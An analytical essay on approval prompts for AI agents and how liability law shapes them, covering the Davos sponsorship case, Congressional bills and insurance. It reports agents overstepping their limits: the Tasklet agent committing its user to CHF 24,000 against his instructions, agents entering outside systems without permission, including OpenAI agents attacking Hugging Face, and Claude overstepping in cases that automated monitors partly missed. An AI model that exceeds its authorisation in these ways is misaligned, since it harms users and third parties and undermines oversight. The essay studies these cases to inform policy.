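Developers have responded by asking users for approval less often. Anthropic found in internal use that running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could act freely inside the sandbox and needed approval only to access anything outside it. The remaining prompts should be more worth reading, but Anthropic didn't report whether people read them more carefully.

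In March 2026 Anthropic went further and offered a mode in which software, instead of the user, judges most of the risky steps. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the software missed 17%, or about nine, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Missing 17% looks better than the 55% of unsafe requests that people approved in the experiment, though the sample was small and the two sets of tasks were very different. If further tests confirm the result, it will be hard to argue that user approval is safer for routine coding.

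In a related change, OpenAI stopped relying on extra-cautious instructions to keep its models from overwriting users' work, and instead trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites while acting more independently. The score for avoiding overwrites fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for both avoiding them and finishing the task correctly stayed at 0.44.

### What people want to approve

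People don't want an approval prompt for everything, and the danger of a task doesn't fully predict when they do want one. For *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5 on several measures.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
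|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to anyone, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. One admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission, even if it did the job competently.

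The submission check had the highest stakes, but students were least interested in a prompt there. The agent only named a file, which they could open and check before handing it in. The email seems to have bothered them because it reached another person and couldn't be unsent. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate those two features. Students also rated the email task least successful, so some of their regret may have been about the email itself.

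Each student sent one email. Someone whose agent sends forty a day may want fewer approval prompts within a few days, which would explain why the students asked for more while experienced Claude Code users switch them off.

Programmers at Microsoft also want a say before the AI's work takes effect. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,535 comments from 448 of them about where they did and didn't want AI involved in *You Shall Not Pass!*. In 74% of the comments, the programmer wanted AI work to take effect only after their approval, or wanted even less AI involvement. In another 10%, the AI could go ahead unless the programmer stopped it, and in 16% it could act with minimal human involvement.

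Programmers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Each standard deviation increase in accountability multiplied the odds of allowing it by 0.82, which would cut a 60% chance to about 55%. One explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it and makes me partially responsible". Accountability had no clear effect on whether programmers would go further and replace required approval with an optional veto. They were more willing to do so when the task was mentally demanding, although those are presumably the tasks that most need an outside check.

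These associations come from one company and are based on what people wrote, not what they did. If they hold more widely, telling users that they will be held responsible for an agent's mistakes may not make them approve its actions more carefully. Some users would do the task themselves instead, much as some pilots flew less after losing the right to sue.

### Terms of use

A developer's terms of use usually protect it from liability for a customer's financial losses even before the customer approves any action. In their standard American consumer terms in 2025, OpenAI told users to check the accuracy of its output before relying on it, and Anthropic warned that its AI's actions might contain errors or not do what the user intended. Both companies capped their liability at $100 or the customer's recent payments, whichever was greater.

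If a developer's liability is capped at a year of payments, it owes a user who pays $20 a month at most $240. If the agent wastes $31,000, the user bears more than 99% of the loss. Having the user click to approve the purchase could save the developer at most the $240 it would still owe under the cap.

This suggests that liability to customers explains little of why agents ask before buying things. If a court enforces the liability cap, asking first saves the developer almost nothing in damages. The developer has better reasons to ask, such as keeping customers, avoiding payment disputes and stopping hijacked agents. The cap is much weaker against regulators and does little or nothing to limit claims for physical injury, so legal motives for a prompt should be stronger where an agent can hurt someone.

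### Signed authorisation and disputed purchases

Payment companies are building systems that record exactly what a user authorised. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user can sign an approval for specific goods at a set price, or sign general conditions in advance and let the agent shop within them. This record could help either side in a dispute, depending on what the user signed.

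In April 2026, American Express pledged to cover some mistakes by AI agents (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). According to the company's *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered with American Express and must send it the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated. If the agent then buys something different, American Express covers the full price and other reasonable charges. The customer must first try to return the item where possible.

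If a cardholder authorises "a white kettle, under $60" and the agent buys a black one for $85, the claim looks strong because both the colour and the price are wrong. If the cardholder asked for "the best kettle", American Express may reject the claim because nobody can verify which kettle is best. A precise instruction therefore protects the customer, whereas in the ferry case the record of approval mostly helped the developer.

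The result could change if the cardholder also approved the black kettle at checkout. American Express might then treat the second approval as the authorisation and conclude that the agent had followed it. The full terms weren't available when American Express announced the scheme, and it reserved the right to change those it had published. The protection was still only planned, and it would be limited to credit cards issued by American Express in the United States.

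American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a merchant can argue that someone who gave an agent their card authorised it to spend. American Express has agreed to pay in some of these cases, which leaves its customers better protected than those without such a scheme and gives it a reason to keep agents that make too many mistakes off its register.

### The Davos sponsorship

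Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small start-up in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One evening in January he asked an agent called Tasklet to arrange it and went to bed. Overnight the agent looked up people connected with the event, texted them and had a long exchange with a Swiss businessman. By morning, against Heyneman's original instructions, it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

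He couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend, The Star reports. The organisers lost a sponsorship they thought they had sold.

Andrew Lee runs Shortwave, the company that built Tasklet. He advised letting an agent draft any number of emails, but said "you prevent it from actually sending an email without checking with you first". It isn't clear whether "you" means the company or the customer, a distinction that would matter a great deal in a lawsuit.

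Checking every message would have stopped the sponsorship, but it would also have made the agent fairly useless overnight. If it sent forty messages, Heyneman would have woken up to a pile of unsent introductions, and the one that mattered would have looked much like the rest. A better rule would let it talk freely and stop it before it agreed to pay anyone. It would then have asked him once, with a prompt along these lines:

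> **Accept this sponsorship?** You would owe CHF 24,000 (about $31,000). You asked for a speaking slot or meetings and have not approved any spending. Accepting may be legally binding. **Decline / Ask about unpaid options / Accept**

The agent could have told the businessman that it needed Heyneman's agreement and waited until Heyneman woke up. He might have lost the slot because of the delay, but that is a small loss here. If reading the prompt costs $2 of his time and he would catch 90% of unwanted deals, asking is worthwhile whenever there is more than about a one in 14,000 chance that he doesn't want a $31,000 commitment.

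| What Heyneman sees | What probably happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | The agent accepts | The organisers if the agent had no authority to bind him, otherwise Heyneman |
| "Continue this conversation?" | He says yes and the agent accepts | Much the same, though the organisers have a better argument that he gave it authority |
| The full prompt, and he declines | No sponsorship | Nobody |
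| The full prompt, and he accepts | He owes the money | Heyneman |

Shortwave doesn't appear in the last column because Heyneman would have to recover the money from it afterwards. Yao thinks Heyneman should be able to. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who is told what to achieve and decides how to do it. The person who hires a contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongful methods, so Yao would hold the company responsible for letting the agent negotiate without a spending limit or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent sign contracts without restrictions, he would share the fault.

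The comparison explains well who could have prevented the mistake, but the contractor rule is about wrongful harm to others, which is a slightly different legal question. Whether a deal binds Heyneman depends on whether he gave the agent authority to make it, or led the organisers to think he had. Because his loss was purely financial, his claim against Shortwave would rest mainly on his contract with the company, where a liability cap could leave him with very little.

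### When leaving out the prompt is the defect

The law also gives developers a reason to have agents ask for approval more often, because a missing approval step is an easy design defect to allege. Rival products often have the step, and a plaintiff can use the log to show that the prompt never appeared. Heyneman's lawyer could also quote Lee's advice about checking before sending. For Yao, the steps that call for confirmation include those that the user can't reverse, that affect other people or that have legal consequences.

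He points out that coding agents mostly decide when to ask for approval based on technical risks. An agent may prompt the user before running a command that accesses the internet, but treat an email that commits the user to $31,000 as ordinary text. It can therefore ask dozens of questions a day without asking about the action that would matter in court.

A developer could respond to liability by working out which steps are legally serious, or by adding approval prompts everywhere. The second option is cheaper, and it looks better in hindsight because a jury sees only the action that went wrong and hears that a single click would have prevented it. The jury doesn't see the 5,000 other actions for which the same rule would have produced a pointless prompt, or how tired the user would have been by the time the important one appeared.

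As with hard stops in chatbots, it would be fairer to judge the proposed rule across all the occasions when it would apply. A prompt before any commitment over $1,000 would easily pass this test because most people make few of those, but a prompt before every email may not, at least for someone who uses an agent to answer routine enquiries. Plaintiffs would lose some cases under this test, but developers would have less reason to ask users too many questions.

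A single early approval is even less convincing as consent when an agent runs continuously. Yao notes that a permissions prompt at setup does little once an agent has been acting for weeks. A user who approved "manage my email" in the autumn hasn't meaningfully agreed to whatever the agent sends in the spring. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", which it describes as always-on agents.

### Which prompts look like blame shifting

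The sponsorship prompt above would be a safety measure even if Shortwave's lawyers had written it, because it shows the user the price and what he asked for, and lets him back out. A preview of an email to a professor also protects the student, who knows what the email should say.

A prompt such as "Continue this conversation?" looks like blame shifting, because users can't see what they are agreeing to. So does a line of code shown with an "Allow" button to someone who can't read code. A programmer might catch a mistake in the same line, so whether a prompt shifts blame can depend on who reads it. A setup screen that asks for permission to do everything is worse than either, because the user has to approve the agent's mistakes in advance.

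It is much harder to tell why a company chose a particular prompt. Asking before a purchase prevents mistakes, reassures customers and produces a record for court, and a company that cared about only one of these might build the same screen. Removing prompts is slightly better evidence of motive, because a developer that mainly wanted a record of consent would be unlikely to remove 84% of them, as Anthropic did in its own use of the sandbox. But a user's decision to switch on automatic approval also leaves a record, and a lawyer might prefer one broad consent to many hurried ones.

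A company's choice of what to measure may reveal more about the purpose of its approval prompts. OpenAI publishes how reliably its models ask for confirmation, which is useful but doesn't show whether asking helped. A company that wanted its prompts to prevent harm would also want to know how many mistakes users catch when prompted. It could find out by adding harmless errors to test purchases, but it would have to be willing to have a low catch rate on record.

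## Legal rules that would change what is handed back

American law rarely requires a company to find out how many mistakes users catch when its agent asks for approval. A legislature could instead change how much that approval protects the company in court. In the autumn of 2026, several members of Congress proposed rules that would do this, although they were more concerned with hacking by agents than with shopping. AI companies had disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems without permission. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

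The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc also quotes, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable.

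The gap is widest in criminal law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers could already be used to hold AI companies to account in civil courts. California's AB 316 also stops civil defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense. But none of these helps a prosecutor who must prove that a person intended a break-in.

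### Three bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the hacking law to create criminal and civil liability for developers and for operators, the people or businesses that run an agent. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

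Under those tests, a user who clicked "Continue?" without any hint of a break-in would probably not be liable. The developer would then have a reason to add a warning such as "This may enter a system you don't own." The warning might prevent some break-ins, but it would also be evidence that a user who approved the action knew about the risk.

The bill could also lead to more refusals. Many companies pay testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and a developer might decide that its agent shouldn't help with any of this work. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and a developer can't offset that risk by raising its prices, as it can with damages.

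Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) is more general. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. An approval prompt would therefore lose its value as proof of care, which could otherwise clear the developer completely in a case like the ferry fire.

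Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and allow claims against developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* lists four grounds for these claims: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue, according to Drug and Device Law (2025).

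The bill's biggest change would be to stop developers from arguing that their AI is a service. Approval prompts would keep much of their current value, because the bill's design claim, as reproduced on congress.wiki, depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. Plaintiffs would also have to show that a better design was feasible, and if the AI lacked a confirmation step, they could easily propose adding one.

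None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Trahan had released hers only as a discussion draft. Pending bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

State law may matter more in the meantime, unless Congress overrides it. The AI LEAD Act would let states adopt stricter rules. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Depending on its final wording, such a law could override AB 316, or Colorado's ban on contracts that shift liability for discrimination to the other company.

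### Strict liability that ignores the approval

Supporters of strict liability stress that carelessness is hard to prove. The developer holds the evidence about a model's design, training and safety testing, so the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has drafted a model state bill, argues that victims can't be expected to show what went wrong. It also complains that frontier developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) adds that strict liability would move risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues.

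Strict liability alone wouldn't remove the approval discount. In the ferry fire, a jury could still shift ten percentage points of fault to the user who clicked, which would save the developer $10,000 under several liability. Removing that saving would also require a rule that a user's approval doesn't reduce what the developer owes a stranger. The EU's new directive already has this effect.

The rule's main drawback is that it can lead a developer to refuse risky orders unless it can charge more for them. This happened in the hose example, where the developer paid the whole loss either way, though it also stopped asking pointless questions.

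The refusals matter less if the liability rule covers fewer cases. In *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI-related cyber incident. A 2025 Rhode Island bill covered only people who weren't using the AI. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that if a claim would normally depend on a human's state of mind, the bill would have the court presume that the AI had the required one. The developer could try to rebut the presumption.

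Limiting the rule to strangers' losses makes sense. A ferry passenger can't read the agent's prompts, but the user sometimes can. The pilots who lost their right to sue had fewer accidents, so users' own losses could stay under a rule that gives them some reason to pay attention.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but ease the problem of proof. If a model's action closely resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people could legitimately expect, he would let the victim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful, so a good approval step would remain useful. This rule seems to suit an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers better than one that orders the wrong hose, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

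Strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it has. The start-up with $50,000 would still owe $1 million but pay only $50,000. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) addresses part of this problem by extending liability to companies that modify, distribute or deploy a frontier model, provided their contribution to the harm wasn't too remote.

### Making careless companies pay for everyone

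Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The victim would usually collect all damages from the company.

Their leaked-manuscript case shows how much the proposal could help. One participant moved blame from the AI and the company to the author and the editor. If the editor had no money, the author would then recover only $30,000 of a $100,000 loss. Under the proposal, the author would recover $75,000, or $90,000 if the participant had kept the author's share of the blame at the original 10%. The proposal therefore protects victims when blame moves to the user, but they still recover less when blame moves to them.

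A careless developer would no longer save anything by getting approval from a user who has no money. Approval from a user who can pay would still be worth something, because the developer could ask that user to repay part of the damages. Approval would also become more valuable as proof of care. In the ferry fire, a developer that convinced the jury its prompt was reasonable would avoid $90,000 in damages, rather than the $60,000 it would avoid now.

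With the ferry fire's fault shares and the hose example's other numbers, the developer would start asking for approval at $1.85 of expected harm instead of $2.00, and start refusing at $3.97 instead of $7.14. These figures assume that juries find the developer careless whenever something goes wrong, and that the user can never pay. Even so, they suggest that the proposal would change refusals much more than approval requests.

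The proposal could also be very hard on users. If the developer went bankrupt, a user with 30% of the fault and some savings could owe the ferry passenger all $90,000. Legislators could avoid this by applying the rule only to businesses. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state bills already propose joint liability between developers and deployers.

Some evidence suggests that juries would apply the rule as intended, since few mock jurors changed their fault percentages after learning about a threshold. The evidence on behaviour is less encouraging. Preventable complications in American births fell after states limited joint and several liability, though that result may not carry over to AI.

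### Credit only for a real choice

Courts could instead reduce the developer's share of liability only if the user could have seen what was about to happen, recognised the mistake and stopped it in time. Much of the reasoning for this rule comes from Herbosch, who argues that making people bear a loss encourages them to take care only if they know enough to do so. Colorado already requires something similar of the person who reconsiders an automated decision, and Britain gives users of self-driving cars time to take over before they become responsible for the driving.

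Suppose the developer in the hose example can use a vague prompt that catches 30% of errors or a clear picture that catches 60%. The developer gets the 80% discount only by using the picture.

| Rule | Cost with the vague prompt | Cost with the picture | Saving from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's cost | $9.00 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| 80% discount for any approval | $1.90 | $1.30 | $0.60 |
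| 80% discount only for a real choice | $7.50 | $1.30 | $6.20 |

These figures are for an old machine, and the last two rows show the developer's costs. The reward for a better prompt goes from much too small to about twice the right size, but overspending on pictures of hoses seems fairly harmless.

The rule would do less to prevent prompts that are clear but unnecessary. With the picture and the discount, the developer would start asking at 54 cents of expected harm, although asking is worthwhile for society only above $3.33. Users would then see so many pictures that they might stop looking at them. A court would have to consider both the prompt on the screen and how many prompts the user had already answered that day.

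Resolving these questions could cost more than the kitchen floor. The law could keep disputes cheap by presuming that a user's approval does not reduce the developer's liability unless the developer has measured how often users catch that kind of mistake. The developer has the logs and can run the tests, and a company whose users catch most such mistakes would want to publish the rate.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the prompt showed the combined consequence, which supports the idea that information matters. It is less clear whether jurors would follow the rule. People in the driving experiment blamed distracted drivers more, despite understanding that these drivers were less able to prevent the crash. An explanation might help, as it did when Avery told participants that research shows handovers set people up to fail.

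This rule does not create a new source of compensation for victims. If the developer is bankrupt, a court's decision to disregard the user's click leaves the injured person no better off.

### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao would judge the developer by how well its agent keeps to the user's plan. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that plans have to be consistent with one another and stable over time. Someone can't rationally plan to catch a train at 8 p.m. and attend a concert across town at the same hour. Yao doesn't claim that an AI has intentions in this sense, but users rely on agents as though they did.

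The standard has four parts. The explanations here apply them to cases from earlier sections.

- **Constraint verification** means checking each step against the user's limits. The Davos agent should have noticed that nobody had approved a budget.
- **Epistemic transparency** means making clear how reliable the agent's information is. An agent that isn't sure a hose fits should show its doubt.
- **Runtime grounding** means checking with the user, or against the facts, while the task is under way. An email agent that has lost the instruction to ask before deleting should stop and ask.
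- **Forensic logging** means keeping a record that lets a court find where the agent left the authorised plan.

The third part would probably change approval requests most. The agent wouldn't need to ask before every email, but it would have to ask when its plan changed from arranging meetings to buying a sponsorship. Yao's test is whether the agent presented that step to the user or simply chose it. The developer would be less liable for a step the user had seen and approved, but a general instruction to "get me into Davos" would barely reduce its liability.

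Yao compares an agent that drifts from its instructions to an employee on a "frolic", a private detour for which the employer usually isn't liable. Strict product liability could then make the developer pay for harm the drift causes. The developer's position is much stronger when the user has approved each part of the plan.

It is hard to decide what the user authorised because, as Yao concedes, the wording of an instruction can point both ways. "Do whatever it takes to get me a slot" might authorise a sponsorship, or it might just be how an excited person talks. Developers could ask users to define every limit at the start, but that would be tedious, and people rarely know in advance which limits will matter.

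A developer that met the standard might owe nothing for harm that still occurred, so some victims would bear their own losses. The standard also wouldn't ensure payment if the developer were insolvent. But it would discourage developers from building agents that never consult the user or do so constantly, which makes it one of the more promising designs for agents that run for hours. Nobody has tested whether courts could apply it consistently.

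### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. The developer would have to publish technical information and explain the system's known limitations to professionals. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

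The RISE Act would make the approval discount almost complete for AI used by professionals. In the hose model, a developer that owes nothing once the user approves never refuses a task, however dangerous. The Act would therefore encourage developers to offer powerful tools to doctors and lawyers while leaving the decision with them. Prices might fall, since the professional or an insurer would pay for more of the mistakes.

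The case for the rule is strong when the professional can easily check the answer. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented, and they kept defending the citations after others questioned them. Looking up the cases would have taken a few minutes, so it is reasonable to hold the lawyers responsible.

The case for a safe harbour is much weaker when the user's check doesn't catch the AI's errors. In one study, clinicians became less accurate when they saw a biased AI's suggestions, and highlighting the parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help. A safe harbour for that kind of tool would remove the developer's legal reason to fix the bias, and the patient might have a claim only against a doctor who had no good way to notice it.

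Other safe harbours depend on following a standard. California's SB 813, another 2025 proposal, would have shielded developers that complied with third-party standards. MultiState reports that some state bills protect companies that follow frameworks such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. These rules are more predictable than a jury, but AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety. A standard that required an approval prompt would be especially prone to this, while one that required users to catch, say, half of the planted errors would be harder to satisfy with paperwork.

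### Compulsory insurance

Mandatory insurance directly addresses the problem of a developer that can't pay for the harm its agent causes. The start-up in the earlier example had only $50,000, so it let its agent risk a $1 million loss without asking because the start-up couldn't lose more than it had. The law could require it to insure the full $1 million. If the insurer charged $10 per task when the agent acted alone and $7 when it asked first, asking would cost the start-up $7.50, including $0.50 for the user's annoyance, compared with $10 for acting alone.

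If customers would pay enough to cover the premium, it would ask, but if its profit were still only $3, it would refuse. With a flat premium, it would keep acting without asking, because each question would cost it 50 cents and save nothing.

Insurers could also make approval prompts worse. A liability insurer pays what the developer owes, so it saves money when a user's approval reduces the developer's liability. It might insist on a prompt that helps win cases even if the prompt catches no mistakes. An insurer that had to pay the victim first, as insurers of self-driving cars must in Britain, would have more reason to care whether the prompt caught mistakes, at least if it couldn't easily recover the money from the user.

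Insurers have difficulty pricing coverage for agents because they still have so little experience with them. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* calls the exposure "uncharted" and gives the hypothetical example of an agent that writes on behalf of a claims adjuster and commits the company to a binding settlement. It also describes a review of an online marketplace for agent add-ons, which found 341 malicious ones that had compromised more than 9,000 installations. At a hypothetical $1,000 per installation, the losses would exceed $9 million. Losses that affect so many customers at once are harder to insure than car crashes, which usually happen separately.

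### Research, innovation and the replies

Ramakrishnan has a more basic worry about relying on lawsuits, which is that a developer that investigates a risk may produce the evidence a plaintiff needs. If testing its prompts would let a developer prevent $500,000 of harm a year but cost it an extra $2 million in lawsuits over past accidents, the developer has a reason not to run the test. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, so a failure to investigate could do a lot of damage.

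Supporters of strict liability can reply that evidence of carelessness costs a developer less if it must pay for past accidents whether or not it was careless, and that the test may still reduce future payments. But the results could help plaintiffs prove that the AI caused their injuries, or persuade a jury to award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks no change to the liability rules can solve the problem. He wants the government, or independent experts with real authority, to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

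Witnesses at the September hearing made compatible proposals. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, asked Congress to require developers to give independent researchers the same access as employees, according to LaCasse. Such researchers could also measure how many mistakes users catch, so a company that might prefer not to know would no longer decide whether this is measured.

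Dean Ball argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that American software has flourished partly because it is so hard to sue over, and that tort liability could bring its growth to a "dramatic halt". Vaccines and rocket launches have also needed special protection from liability. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) similarly objects that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Sales of small aircraft collapsed as manufacturers' liability costs rose, which gives these concerns some support.

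Ball doesn't defend the present arrangement for AI. He suggests, among other things, that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with terms that reflect its risk. Developers would compensate customers under the contract and be shielded from tort claims in return. This could help the hose developer, which needs to charge more for risky orders. A customer with a clear promise of payment may also not need a jury to decide what a click meant.

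A reader replied to Ball that many injured people have no contract with the developer. The burned ferry passenger is one of them. Ball would let the contracts provide for third parties, but the passenger wouldn't be there to negotiate, and what she could demand would depend on what she could win in court. The reader also argued that the developer can improve its product much more easily than a bystander can protect herself. The reply is convincing for strangers, but Ball's proposal looks better for business customers who choose an agent and can compare terms.

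Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that liability does too little about catastrophes. Ball points out that managers tend to disregard such extreme costs, and suggests shared insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards aimed at those risks.

The table compares the rules. Developers haven't yet worked under most of them, so the evidence comes mainly from other fields or covers only part of the prediction.

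| Rule | Approval discount | Acting, asking and refusing | Who pays if the developer can't | Basis for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Small, unless the prompt reveals the risk of hacking | More warnings and more refusals of security work | An operator that knew the risk, otherwise the victim | Theory |
| Strict liability that ignores approval | None | Fewer pointless questions, more refusals or higher prices | The victim, unless another company is liable | Evidence on activity from aircraft; theory for prompts |
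| Joint and several liability for the careless | None if the user is penniless and the developer was careless | More refusals, little change in asking | A careless user or deployer with money | Evidence on mock jurors; theory for developers, with contrary evidence from births |
| Credit only for a real choice | Kept for prompts that work | Better prompts, perhaps still too many | The victim, or a user at fault | Evidence that clearer prompts help; theory for developers |
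| "Reasonable Agent" | Kept for steps the user saw | Questions when the plan changes | The victim, or a user at fault | Theory |
| RISE Act | Almost complete | More advice to professionals, fewer refusals | The professional or their insurer | Evidence that clinicians miss AI errors; theory for developers |
| Compulsory insurance | Unchanged | Depends on how the insurer sets the premium | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Theory |
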